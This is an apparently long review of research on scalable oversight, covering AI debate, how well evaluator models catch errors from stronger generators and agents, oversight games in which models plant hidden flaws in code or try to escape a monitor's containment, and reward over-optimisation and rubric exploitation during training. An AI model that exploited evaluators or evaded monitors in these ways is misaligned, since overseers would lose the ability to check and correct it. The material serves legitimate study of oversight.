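*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of questioning for ordinary language. Two AI systems give competing answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which told the truth. If one debater claims that a patch handles every date correctly, the other can name 29 February, and the judge only has to run the program once with that date. Irving and his colleagues hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

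In the paper's formal model, a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. With a single system offering a single argument, the same judge can settle only questions whose answers have short certificates. In the paper's small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and two debaters who saw the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% on pixels the debaters chose. The debaters could mislead the judge by selecting pixels but could not invent them, which made the judge's task much easier than it would be with free argument.

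After running debates between people, Beth Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* that is easy to miss when assuming perfect play. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that nobody, including the debater, knows which step is wrong. In an invented example, an argument that a patch is safe has 100 steps, and exactly one is false. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the false step. If the judge examines one step at random, it will look fine 99 times out of 100. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

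Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each smaller claim and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim alone. In the example, the estimator can put every step at 99%. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps hold is only 37%, so the argument does not establish that the patch is safe. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no good step to challenge.

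An honest prover with a correct 100-step argument would face the same 37%, and could win only by showing that the 99% estimates should have been 100%. The guarantee therefore covers only "stable" arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence may well be stable, but a long chain that fails if any link fails is not. When the argument is stable, the honest side needs about as much computing power as its opponent. It is unclear how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

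### The dispute over Leike's claim

Debate is useful because confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that there isn't one. A single input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but proving that it has none means showing that it works on every input. Evaluation can therefore be easier than generation when the evaluator is looking for flaws, but not when it has to approve the work.

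In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building AI systems just capable enough to do alignment research and having people evaluate the results. The plan relied on evaluation being easier than generation. Critics replied that selecting a system for proposals that look good to reviewers also selects for proposals that fool them.

One defender answered that it depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, often without any formal statement, and alignment research is probably somewhere in the middle. The critics thought work in those fields was easy to judge because they have precise concepts, which alignment mostly lacks. They also pointed to cryptography, where designing AES, a standard encryption method, may have taken a tenth of the effort of learning to recognise a good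 cipher. There is still no proof that AES is secure.

Another objection is that proposals that only look good may vastly outnumber those that work. In one version, with invented numbers, 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A promising document chosen at random would then work with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. More time for review reduces the number of persuasive failures, but if 2¹⁵⁰ of them remain, the chance of choosing a proposal that works is still negligible.

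The defender replied that the same count applies to documents written by people, yet most persuasive human research is not worthless, because authors don't pick at random from everything that would persuade a reader. The critics only partly accepted the comparison. People can examine their own reasoning and their mistakes are usually honest, whereas training an AI on approval can favour mistakes that look like good work.

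So the useful number is the share of good proposals among those that a particular generator writes and a particular reviewer accepts. Suppose, in another invented case, that one proposal in ten is good and the reviewer accepts every good one. If the reviewer also accepts 5% of the bad ones, about 69% of the accepted proposals are good. If training on the reviewer's approval makes the bad ones so persuasive that the reviewer accepts half of them, the share falls to 18%. The number of possible documents is the same in both cases, but the false acceptance rate is different, and only experiments can show how much training changes it.

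Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people can reject every bad proposal. Rejecting good proposals would matter less, since more computing time can produce others. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. This claim is plausible, but the human evaluator would then depend on an AI evaluator, which also needs checking.

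### What a small evaluator misses about a generator

Approving a generator, as opposed to one of its outputs, means making a claim about its whole distribution. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved a limit on this. They studied generative adversarial networks, whose evaluator, the discriminator, scores how real each image looks. If the discriminator has p parameters, a generator can fool it while producing only about

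p log p / ε²

different images, where ε is the largest difference in average score that counts as being fooled.

The proof builds such a generator by picking m real images at random and having it return one of them each time. For any one discriminator, the average score on these m images differs from the average over all real images by more than ε with a probability of roughly e^(−mε²). But the generator has to fool every discriminator with p parameters, and there are about e^(p log p) of these if discriminators with nearly identical scores are counted as one. Once mε² exceeds p log p, the chance that any of them has a gap larger than ε becomes small. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, m is about 1.4 billion images, which cover very little of the variety in real photographs.

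Every image on the list is real, so even a perfect judge of single images would accept all of them. The theorem is about missing variety and does not show that small evaluators accept bad outputs. In the software example, a reviewer that compares average scores might be unable to tell a broadly skilled writer from one that has memorised a long list of good patches and will fail on the next unfamiliar bug. Making the reviewer larger helps only roughly in proportion to its size, since doubling p slightly more than doubles the list the generator needs.

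A different test can work better than a larger discriminator. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Yi Zhang (2017) looked for near-duplicates in batches of generated faces. If a batch of s faces has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator produces roughly s² distinct faces, by the reasoning of the birthday paradox. For one well-known design, they found duplicates in batches of about 400, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces. People confirmed the duplicates by eye, so the check took little ability once somebody had thought of it.

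### Generation, discrimination and critique in language models

The theory ranks tasks by the effort they require, but a trained model may not be better at the tasks that require less. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) measured three abilities in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Generation is how good a model's answers are, discrimination is how well it can tell good answers from flawed ones, and critique is how well it can point out a flaw so that a person sees it. A critique works as an informal certificate that an answer is bad. On a summarisation task, people who read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. But even large models seemed to detect some flaws that they did not put into words, so their critiques would not alert a person to those flaws.

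Critics have improved since then. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than the model did alone.

Checking is not always easier than making for AI models. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Peter West and colleagues, 2023) found that models could match or beat people at producing answers and still do worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list or answering questions about their own output. *Mind the Gap* (Yuda Song and colleagues, 2024) had models grade their own answers and measured how much keeping the best-graded ones improved accuracy. The benefit generally grew with the computing power used in training,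 but it was small on factual questions, where a model that does not know the answer cannot check it either. On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited, even though a short program can check a grid perfectly. The models tested are well behind the best of 2026, so smaller ones may now benefit too, but there is little reason to use a language model for checks that a short program can do.

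## How well evaluators detect errors by stronger generators

*Mind the Gap* had each model grade its own answers, so the generator and the evaluator always improved together. To separate their effects, an experiment has to pair many evaluators with many generators. It also has to keep the generators fixed, because training a generator against its evaluator changes the mistakes it makes.

### Fifteen evaluators and fifteen generators

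Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both generators and evaluators. Every model attempted each problem 64 times, then evaluated a sample of all 15 models' solutions. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning, all with known answers. The evaluator read the problem and a solution without seeing the known answer, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

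The true positive rate is the share of right solutions that the evaluator accepts. The true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects, or one minus the false acceptance rate. Strong generators fail mainly on hard problems, while weak ones also fail on easy ones, so comparing all their errors would mix up generator strength with problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the true negative rate only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly selected one wrong solution from each generator, and they averaged the results over eight such selections. They measured the true positive rate in the same way, on problems that every generator had got right at least once.

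Evaluators usually accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and nearly all of those by the strongest generators, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected fell steeply as generators improved. In mathematics, the evaluator Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. The decline appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every evaluator, including two that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

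Evaluators often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, so an evaluator that can solve the problem will usually accept a correct solution from any generator. It is more likely to reject a correct solution when the problem is hard, because its own answer may be wrong. In the hard set, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working in 39% of its false rejections.

Wrong solutions are harder to explain, since comparing answers should expose them too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators rely heavily on surface errors, such as contradictions, basic arithmetic slips and missing final answers. A weak generator might write x = 4 on one line and x = 5 on the next, which an evaluator can reject without following the mathematics. A stronger generator might overlook a case and then reason consistently to the wrong answer. When GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong solutions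 for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of more capable generators. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4.1-mini is also an evaluator and may have missed more of the surface errors in the stronger generators' work.

Evaluators also miss some errors because they share the generator's blind spots. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of an evaluator accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced that answer itself.

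### Can a weaker generator catch up?

In the earlier example of two patch writers, the weaker writer produced the worse program because the reviewer's error rates were the same for both. The grid suggests that real evaluators make fewer errors when judging a weaker generator's work. Suppose an evaluator accepts every right solution, along with 83% of a strong generator's wrong ones and 32% of a weak generator's. If the strong generator is right 80% of the time, the weak one needs to be right only about 61% of the time for its accepted solutions to be as reliable as the strong one's.

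Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma 2 27B before filtering, but only 2.5 points less accurate among the solutions that GPT-4o accepted. Filtering helped most for generators in the lower middle of the ability range, which were right fairly often but still made detectable mistakes. Across all the problems in a subject, it usually closed 30% to 50% of the accuracy gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. So capping the generator's capability usually lowers accuracy, but by less than its unfiltered score would suggest.

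### Leniency and discrimination

An evaluator might accept more of a strong generator's errors because it can't tell them from good work, or because it scores everything from that generator higher. Iyengar (2026) tested the second possibility in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* using 19 reward models, which score answers numerically. With a fixed acceptance threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B. When Iyengar reset the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's errors, which is about what chance would produce.

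For this pair of generators, the reward models were more lenient towards the stronger one but no worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer can correct for leniency by resetting the threshold using a labelled sample of the new generator's work. Leniency may also explain some of the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured. Their evaluators already accepted most right solutions, so greater leniency would mainly lead them to accept more errors.

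Fixed software tests have no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared 17 code generators using a standard set of tests as the evaluator and a larger set as the reference. The false acceptance rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Polished writing can't influence a test, so the stronger generators' remaining bugs must have been in behaviour the standard tests did not cover. A weak program tends to fail on ordinary inputs, while a better one may fail only on unusual inputs that the test writer also forgot.

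### Oversight as a game

Engels studied a harder case, where the stronger model is trying to defeat its overseer. Each model played both roles against every other model, and the results gave it two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a probability of winning. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

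p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind therefore has a chance of 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11. At 800 points behind, its chance is 1 in 101.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, Engels used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The model relating general capability g to skill at a game has three parts:

- Below some level g₁, skill stays at a low plateau, because the model cannot really play.
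- Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises in a straight line, with a slope that depends on the game and the role.
- Above g₂, skill stays at a high plateau, because there is nothing more to gain.

A counting game shows why there should be two plateaus. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because any reply leaves 21 one move away. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning totals. A program that gets the rules wrong loses, and one that plays this strategy can't do any better. When language models wrote programs to play the game, their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape.

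Engels then used four games that resemble real oversight more closely.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent by discussion and voting | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Both sides improve, opponents faster |
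| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI contained in a role-played scenario | Overseers improve, opponents stay about the same |

Backdoor Code looks the most worrying for weak overseers. Its slope is steep because more capable opponents were better at writing hidden flaws that worked. A working flaw was no more likely to escape the reviewer if a stronger model had written it. Capping the generator's capability would therefore have helped by preventing working flaws, with little effect on how easy they were to detect. The flaws were simple and often obvious to people, so more realistic ones might give a different result.

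### Nested oversight

When a generator is much more capable than its evaluator, the gap might be easier to manage in small steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The overseer is weaker than the model it oversees at every step, unlike in ALBA, which uses a similar chain but first amplifies each overseer to make it more capable than the agent.

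Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two smaller steps with a 60% chance each would succeed together 36% of the time, which is slightly better than one large step with a 30% chance. Engels calculated the best number of steps for each game when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general capability. The estimated chances of success were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. They differ because general capability translates into playing skill at a different rate in each game.

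Debate's figure is much higher than the others because a judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The calculation gives nested oversight an advantage of only 1.7 points over chance in debate. One useful property of debate is that the debaters' ratings hardly changed with their general capability. They argue against each other, so a stronger pair doesn't necessarily have more power over the judge.

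Adding oversight steps helps most when the overseer has the advantage over an opponent of equal general capability. In some theoretical cases, it raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. When the opponent has the advantage at equal capability, a single step appears to be best because each extra step is another chance to fail.

Nobody ran these chains of oversight. The estimates extrapolate from straight lines fitted to single games, assuming that the lines don't plateau and that the steps are independent. The steps may not be independent, because a flaw that one overseer misses could make its successor a worse overseer. The models were also much less capable than those of 2026, and they were following instructions to act as opponents. The estimates show that the same gap in general capability can lead to very different rates of successful oversight in different tasks, but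 they are poor forecasts for any present system.

### Evaluators trained on older generators

Besides using general-purpose models as evaluators, developers train specialised judges on examples of good and bad answers from the generators available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges evaluate answers from newer generators. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older generators solved 17% to 26% and the newer ones 42% to 50%. The judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same generator and had to choose the right one.

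Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on older generators' answers, using three base models and three training methods. All nine were less accurate on newer generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. A judge that was lenient toward strong generators would raise the scores of both answers in a pair, so leniency can't explain the drop in accuracy.

However, the newer answers were not inherently harder to judge. Nine judges trained on the newer generators' answers beat the older judges on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine did better on them than on the older generators' answers. The older judges therefore struggled mostly because the newer answers were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is easier to fix than a lack of ability, as long as someone can label the new answers. That was possible here because the correct answers were already known, but it would not be possible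 for a generator doing work that people can't check.

The retrained judges also remained usable on older answers, with accuracy between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above that of the original judges. New questions were often harder for the judges than new generators. Judges usually lost between 2 and 10 points on questions absent from their training, even when the answers came from familiar generators, so capping the generator would not prevent this loss.

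### The size of the gap and the type of task

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, weakening the generator made its errors easier to detect for almost every evaluator. Strengthening the evaluator helped on average, but the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problem.

On problems of medium difficulty, evaluators' accuracy at checking solutions rose almost linearly with the number of problems they could solve. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard verbal reasoning problems, it could fall below 50%. Suppose a question has three options and the evaluator always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer and accepts the half of the wrong answers that match its own, so its average accuracy on right and wrong answers is only 25%.

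On easy problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly every problem, but their accuracy as evaluators still differed by about 10 points. Being able to do a task is not enough to recognise every mistake in it. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, and neither evaluator improved the results by more than about 10 points. This favours limiting the generator over using a better evaluator, at least within the range tested. GPT-4o was only somewhat stronger than the strongest generators, and an evaluator much stronger than them might do better.

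The type of task matters at least as much as the size of the capability gap. In the oversight games, the type of task determined whether extra general capability helped the overseer or its opponent more. A pattern found in one kind of task may also not hold in another. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that evaluators were more likely to accept a web-browsing agent's failed work if other agents had solved the same task. Li expected the same for agents that repair software but found the reverse. Evaluators accepted failed repairs 38 to 48 percentage points less often when all the other agents had solved the problem than when none had.

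### From answers to agents

Agents carry out tasks over many steps, and their failures can be harder to see than a wrong answer. In Li's main experiment, 35 coding agents each wrote patches for the same 250 reported software problems. The agents shared a simple framework but differed in model or settings, and they resolved between 20% and 78% of the problems according to the projects' tests. Three language models then read each problem and patch and judged, without running the patch, whether it worked.

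For the typical agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66% of the failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. On the same problems, evaluators accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the more capable half of the agents than for the rest. A follow-up with eight agents built on another framework found the same pattern. The pattern closely matches the question-answering results, but it is correlational, because Li did not vary any agent's capability directly.

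The evaluators also accepted more of the stronger agents' good patches, but this increase was smaller than the one for bad patches, so the gap between the two acceptance rates narrowed. Leniency could still explain part of this, since the acceptance rate for good patches had less room to rise. Persuasive explanations are an unlikely cause, because the evaluators had seen only the patches, and showing them the agent's closing message in a randomised test made no detectable difference on average.

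A patch that fails the tests isn't always wrong, because some tests require behavior that the bug report didn't describe. Li had another model compare each patch in a sample with the project maintainers' fix. Its verdict contradicted the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most evaluators had accepted. Adjusting for such disagreements lowered the average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points and hardly changed their association with capability.

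Results were less clear for customer-service agents. In simulated retail conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, judged by the final state of the shop's database. Three of four evaluators also rated Claude higher, but the fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The shop's policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations, but the database check did not test for it. An agent's habits can therefore affect an evaluator's verdict as much as the agent's capability does, though it is debatable whether GPT-6 Sol or the database check was wrong here.

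What the evaluator sees also matters more when it judges agents, because an agent's final message may leave out most of what happened. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk without changing the final reply. A 14-billion-parameter evaluator that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault and flagged none of 100 correct runs. This result is probably close to a best case, because each fault affected a single step in a very orderly environment.

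Giving evaluators more information doesn't always help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether evaluators could tell customer-service runs that had succeeded from those that only appeared to. Some evaluators had the full specification of the task, which was more than the agent had. Given one run of each kind, even the best setup would have ranked them correctly no more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

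Detection is also useful only if it leads to a good decision. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), a small model warned buyers in simulated negotiations when a seller concealed a defect. Buyers walked away more often after a warning, but less capable buyers still accepted some bad deals. Warnings that could stop a sale directly would protect these buyers better.

Developers can't measure an evaluator's error rates once and use them to correct all later scores. When Li used the error rates for one version of a coding agent to correct the scores of the next, the average error in comparing the two versions grew from 3.8 points to 19.5. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. The safer method is to check a fresh sample of each new agent's work by other means, such as running tests.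 So far, evaluators save little of that effort. In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, adding an evaluator's verdicts to the test results narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%.

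## What happens when a generator is trained against its evaluator

Training a generator on an evaluator's scores can lead to over-optimisation, where these proxy scores keep rising after true quality starts to fall.

### How over-optimisation happens

Suppose a developer trains a model to write patches using scores from a reviewer model, which was trained on human comparisons of pairs of patches. The better patch in each pair usually had more comments, so the reviewer learned to give some credit for comments.

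At first the writer's score and the quality of its patches rise together, because most ways of raising a low score are real improvements. Real improvements then become harder to find, while comments stay easy to add, so the writer adds them until its patches have far more comments than any the reviewer saw in training. More comments no longer mean a better patch, but the reviewer still rewards them, so the score keeps rising while the patches get worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces the problem to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so a good output and a bad one can get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

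Random errors in the scores would not cause this decline. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, so expected quality rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to outputs moving outside the range the evaluator was trained on.

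### The over-optimisation laws of 2022

Having people judge quality throughout training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher, and then optimised generators against the smaller models.

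Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original one. The average gain in true quality, R, closely followed two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α represents the benefit of optimisation and β the growing harm. Their values depend on the evaluator and differ between the two methods. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

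True quality peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β times that distance.

For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 drafts.

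| Drafts | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first 64 drafts provide more than 90% of the possible gain, and 60,000 drafts do barely better. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, then used it to predict results for 60,000.

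Reinforcement learning usually moves a generator much further before quality peaks. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, also invented, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to 55 nats and a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations.

A larger evaluator made the peak later and higher. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted evaluators of every size, while β fell smoothly as the evaluator grew. Small changes in β have a large effect because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and doubles the gain there, from 1.5 to 3. More training data also helped, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

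The size of the generator mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using evaluators of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger generator started out better and gained less from optimisation. Both generators reached their best true quality at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy score and true quality. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable generator over-optimises sooner, but it comes from only two generators, neither of which could manipulate an evaluator on purpose. Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may not hold for generators that can.

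### Why the evaluator's data limits useful optimisation

The 2022 laws lacked a clean formula for the effect of the evaluator's training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model. The model has many possible responses, whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The evaluator has learned from M comparisons, and optimisation may move the generator by at most K nats.

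The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The evaluator has no information about any other response, so the expected quality of a response chosen from the rest is just the mean. Even if it perfectly ranks the responses it has seen, it can only find the best of about 2pM draws. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

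The second limit comes from K. Picking the best of n drafts with perfect knowledge gains at most σ√(2 ln n) and moves the generator by roughly ln n nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that no other way of using K nats can gain more than σ√(2K). Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Ignoring constants, the ceiling is √min(log M, K). Once K reaches about ln(pM), the evaluator provides no further information, so more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and may reduce quality if the evaluator is imperfect.

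In a hypothetical case with p = 0.01 and M = 100,000 comparisons, the useful budget is about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-n would use this up with about 2,700 drafts. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many drafts, but would raise the ceiling on quality only from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. Each evaluator chose among up to 8,192 answers. The best gain grew roughly as √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparison labels had no noise. For the smallest evaluator, ln M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments covered only selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed generator, so reinforcement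 learning may behave differently.

This ceiling does not depend on the generator's size, so capping the generator would not raise it. But the model assumes that the generator starts with no information about which of its responses are good. A strong generator may already have much of this information, and could then gain more from the same comparisons.

### Evaluators that score well and train badly

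Many newer evaluators are language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such evaluators on creative writing, where no program can check the result. The generator wrote two stories for each prompt, the evaluator picked one, and training made the generator more likely to write stories like the winner. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit users' votes, served as the reference for true quality. Its choices determined the Elo rating of each version of each generator.

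A generator with 4 billion parameters benefited from evaluators larger than itself. With evaluators that gave only a verdict, its peak rating was 1,488 when the evaluator had 4 billion parameters, 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. The pattern was less regular with evaluators that reasoned before giving a verdict, as the generator did slightly better with the 8-billion-parameter evaluator than with the 14-billion-parameter one.

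The better way to divide parameters between generator and evaluator also depended on the type of evaluator. Raychev and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter generator paired with a 4-billion-parameter evaluator against the reverse arrangement, averaging each generator's five best ratings. The larger generator averaged higher with verdict-only evaluators (1,645 to 1,513), but the smaller generator, paired with the larger evaluator, did better with reasoning evaluators (1,488 to 1,402).

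On a fixed test of story pairs, reasoning evaluators agreed with the reference more often than verdict-only evaluators at every size. But verdict-only evaluators trained the better generator in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between versions of the same evaluator. A version with 79.2% accuracy, saved partway through training, trained a better generator than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

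A fixed test counts all mistakes equally, but in training, mistakes on some pairs can change the generator much more than mistakes on others. The generator also keeps producing new kinds of story that are not in the test. Raychev and colleagues suggested this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

The reference model may have been biased towards evaluators like itself, since it was also a verdict-only model from the same family. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from verdict-only training about half the time (42 of 80 cases). In one highly rated verdict-only run, 94% of the stories began with the same line, so the generator may have been exploiting weaknesses in the reference model as well. The finding that fixed-test accuracy is a poor guide to training seems better supported than the finding that verdict-only evaluators have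 an advantage.

### Exploiting a rubric

Some evaluators mark answers against a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator to answer medical and science questions. In some runs the evaluator was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76% to 83% of criteria before training. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%.

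Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the evaluator had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance in the rubric, that all three panel models rejected. With the weaker evaluator, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger evaluator, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

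The exploitation rate can rise even if the evaluator becomes no easier to fool, because once the generator meets most of the criteria it can actually meet, a larger share of new credits will be mistakes. The types of mistake are consistent with this. The most common was giving credit when only one of a criterion's two requirements was met. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training and was similar for both evaluators, so the generator does not seem to have kept finding new ways to fool them.

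True quality still suffered with the weaker evaluator. On HealthBench, an independent medical test, the generator trained on that evaluator's scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained on the stronger evaluator's scores kept nearly all of its gain.

Even the stronger evaluator could not make up for a rubric that rewarded the wrong things, and a more capable one would not either. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained generator's answer 85.8% of the time when it applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained generator's answer 78.4% of the time when it judged overall quality without the rubric. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After training, answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

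### Do larger generators over-optimise sooner?

If larger generators found an evaluator's weaknesses sooner, that would be a direct reason to cap the generator during training, but the evidence is mixed. Some methods train the generator directly on people's choices between pairs of outputs, with no separate evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. It also reports that smaller generators rely more on simple features such as length, so in that respect they are more prone to shortcuts than larger ones.

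| Work | Generators (parameters) | Evaluator | Effect of a larger generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | Reward models of 12 million and 3 billion | Peak at almost the same KL divergence |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Several sizes | None | Less reliance on length |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | 4 billion, reasons first | Higher peak, but earlier decline |
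| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | 4 billion, verdict only | Higher quality |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14 and 32 billion | GPT-4o-mini | Exploitation rate rises by a similar amount |

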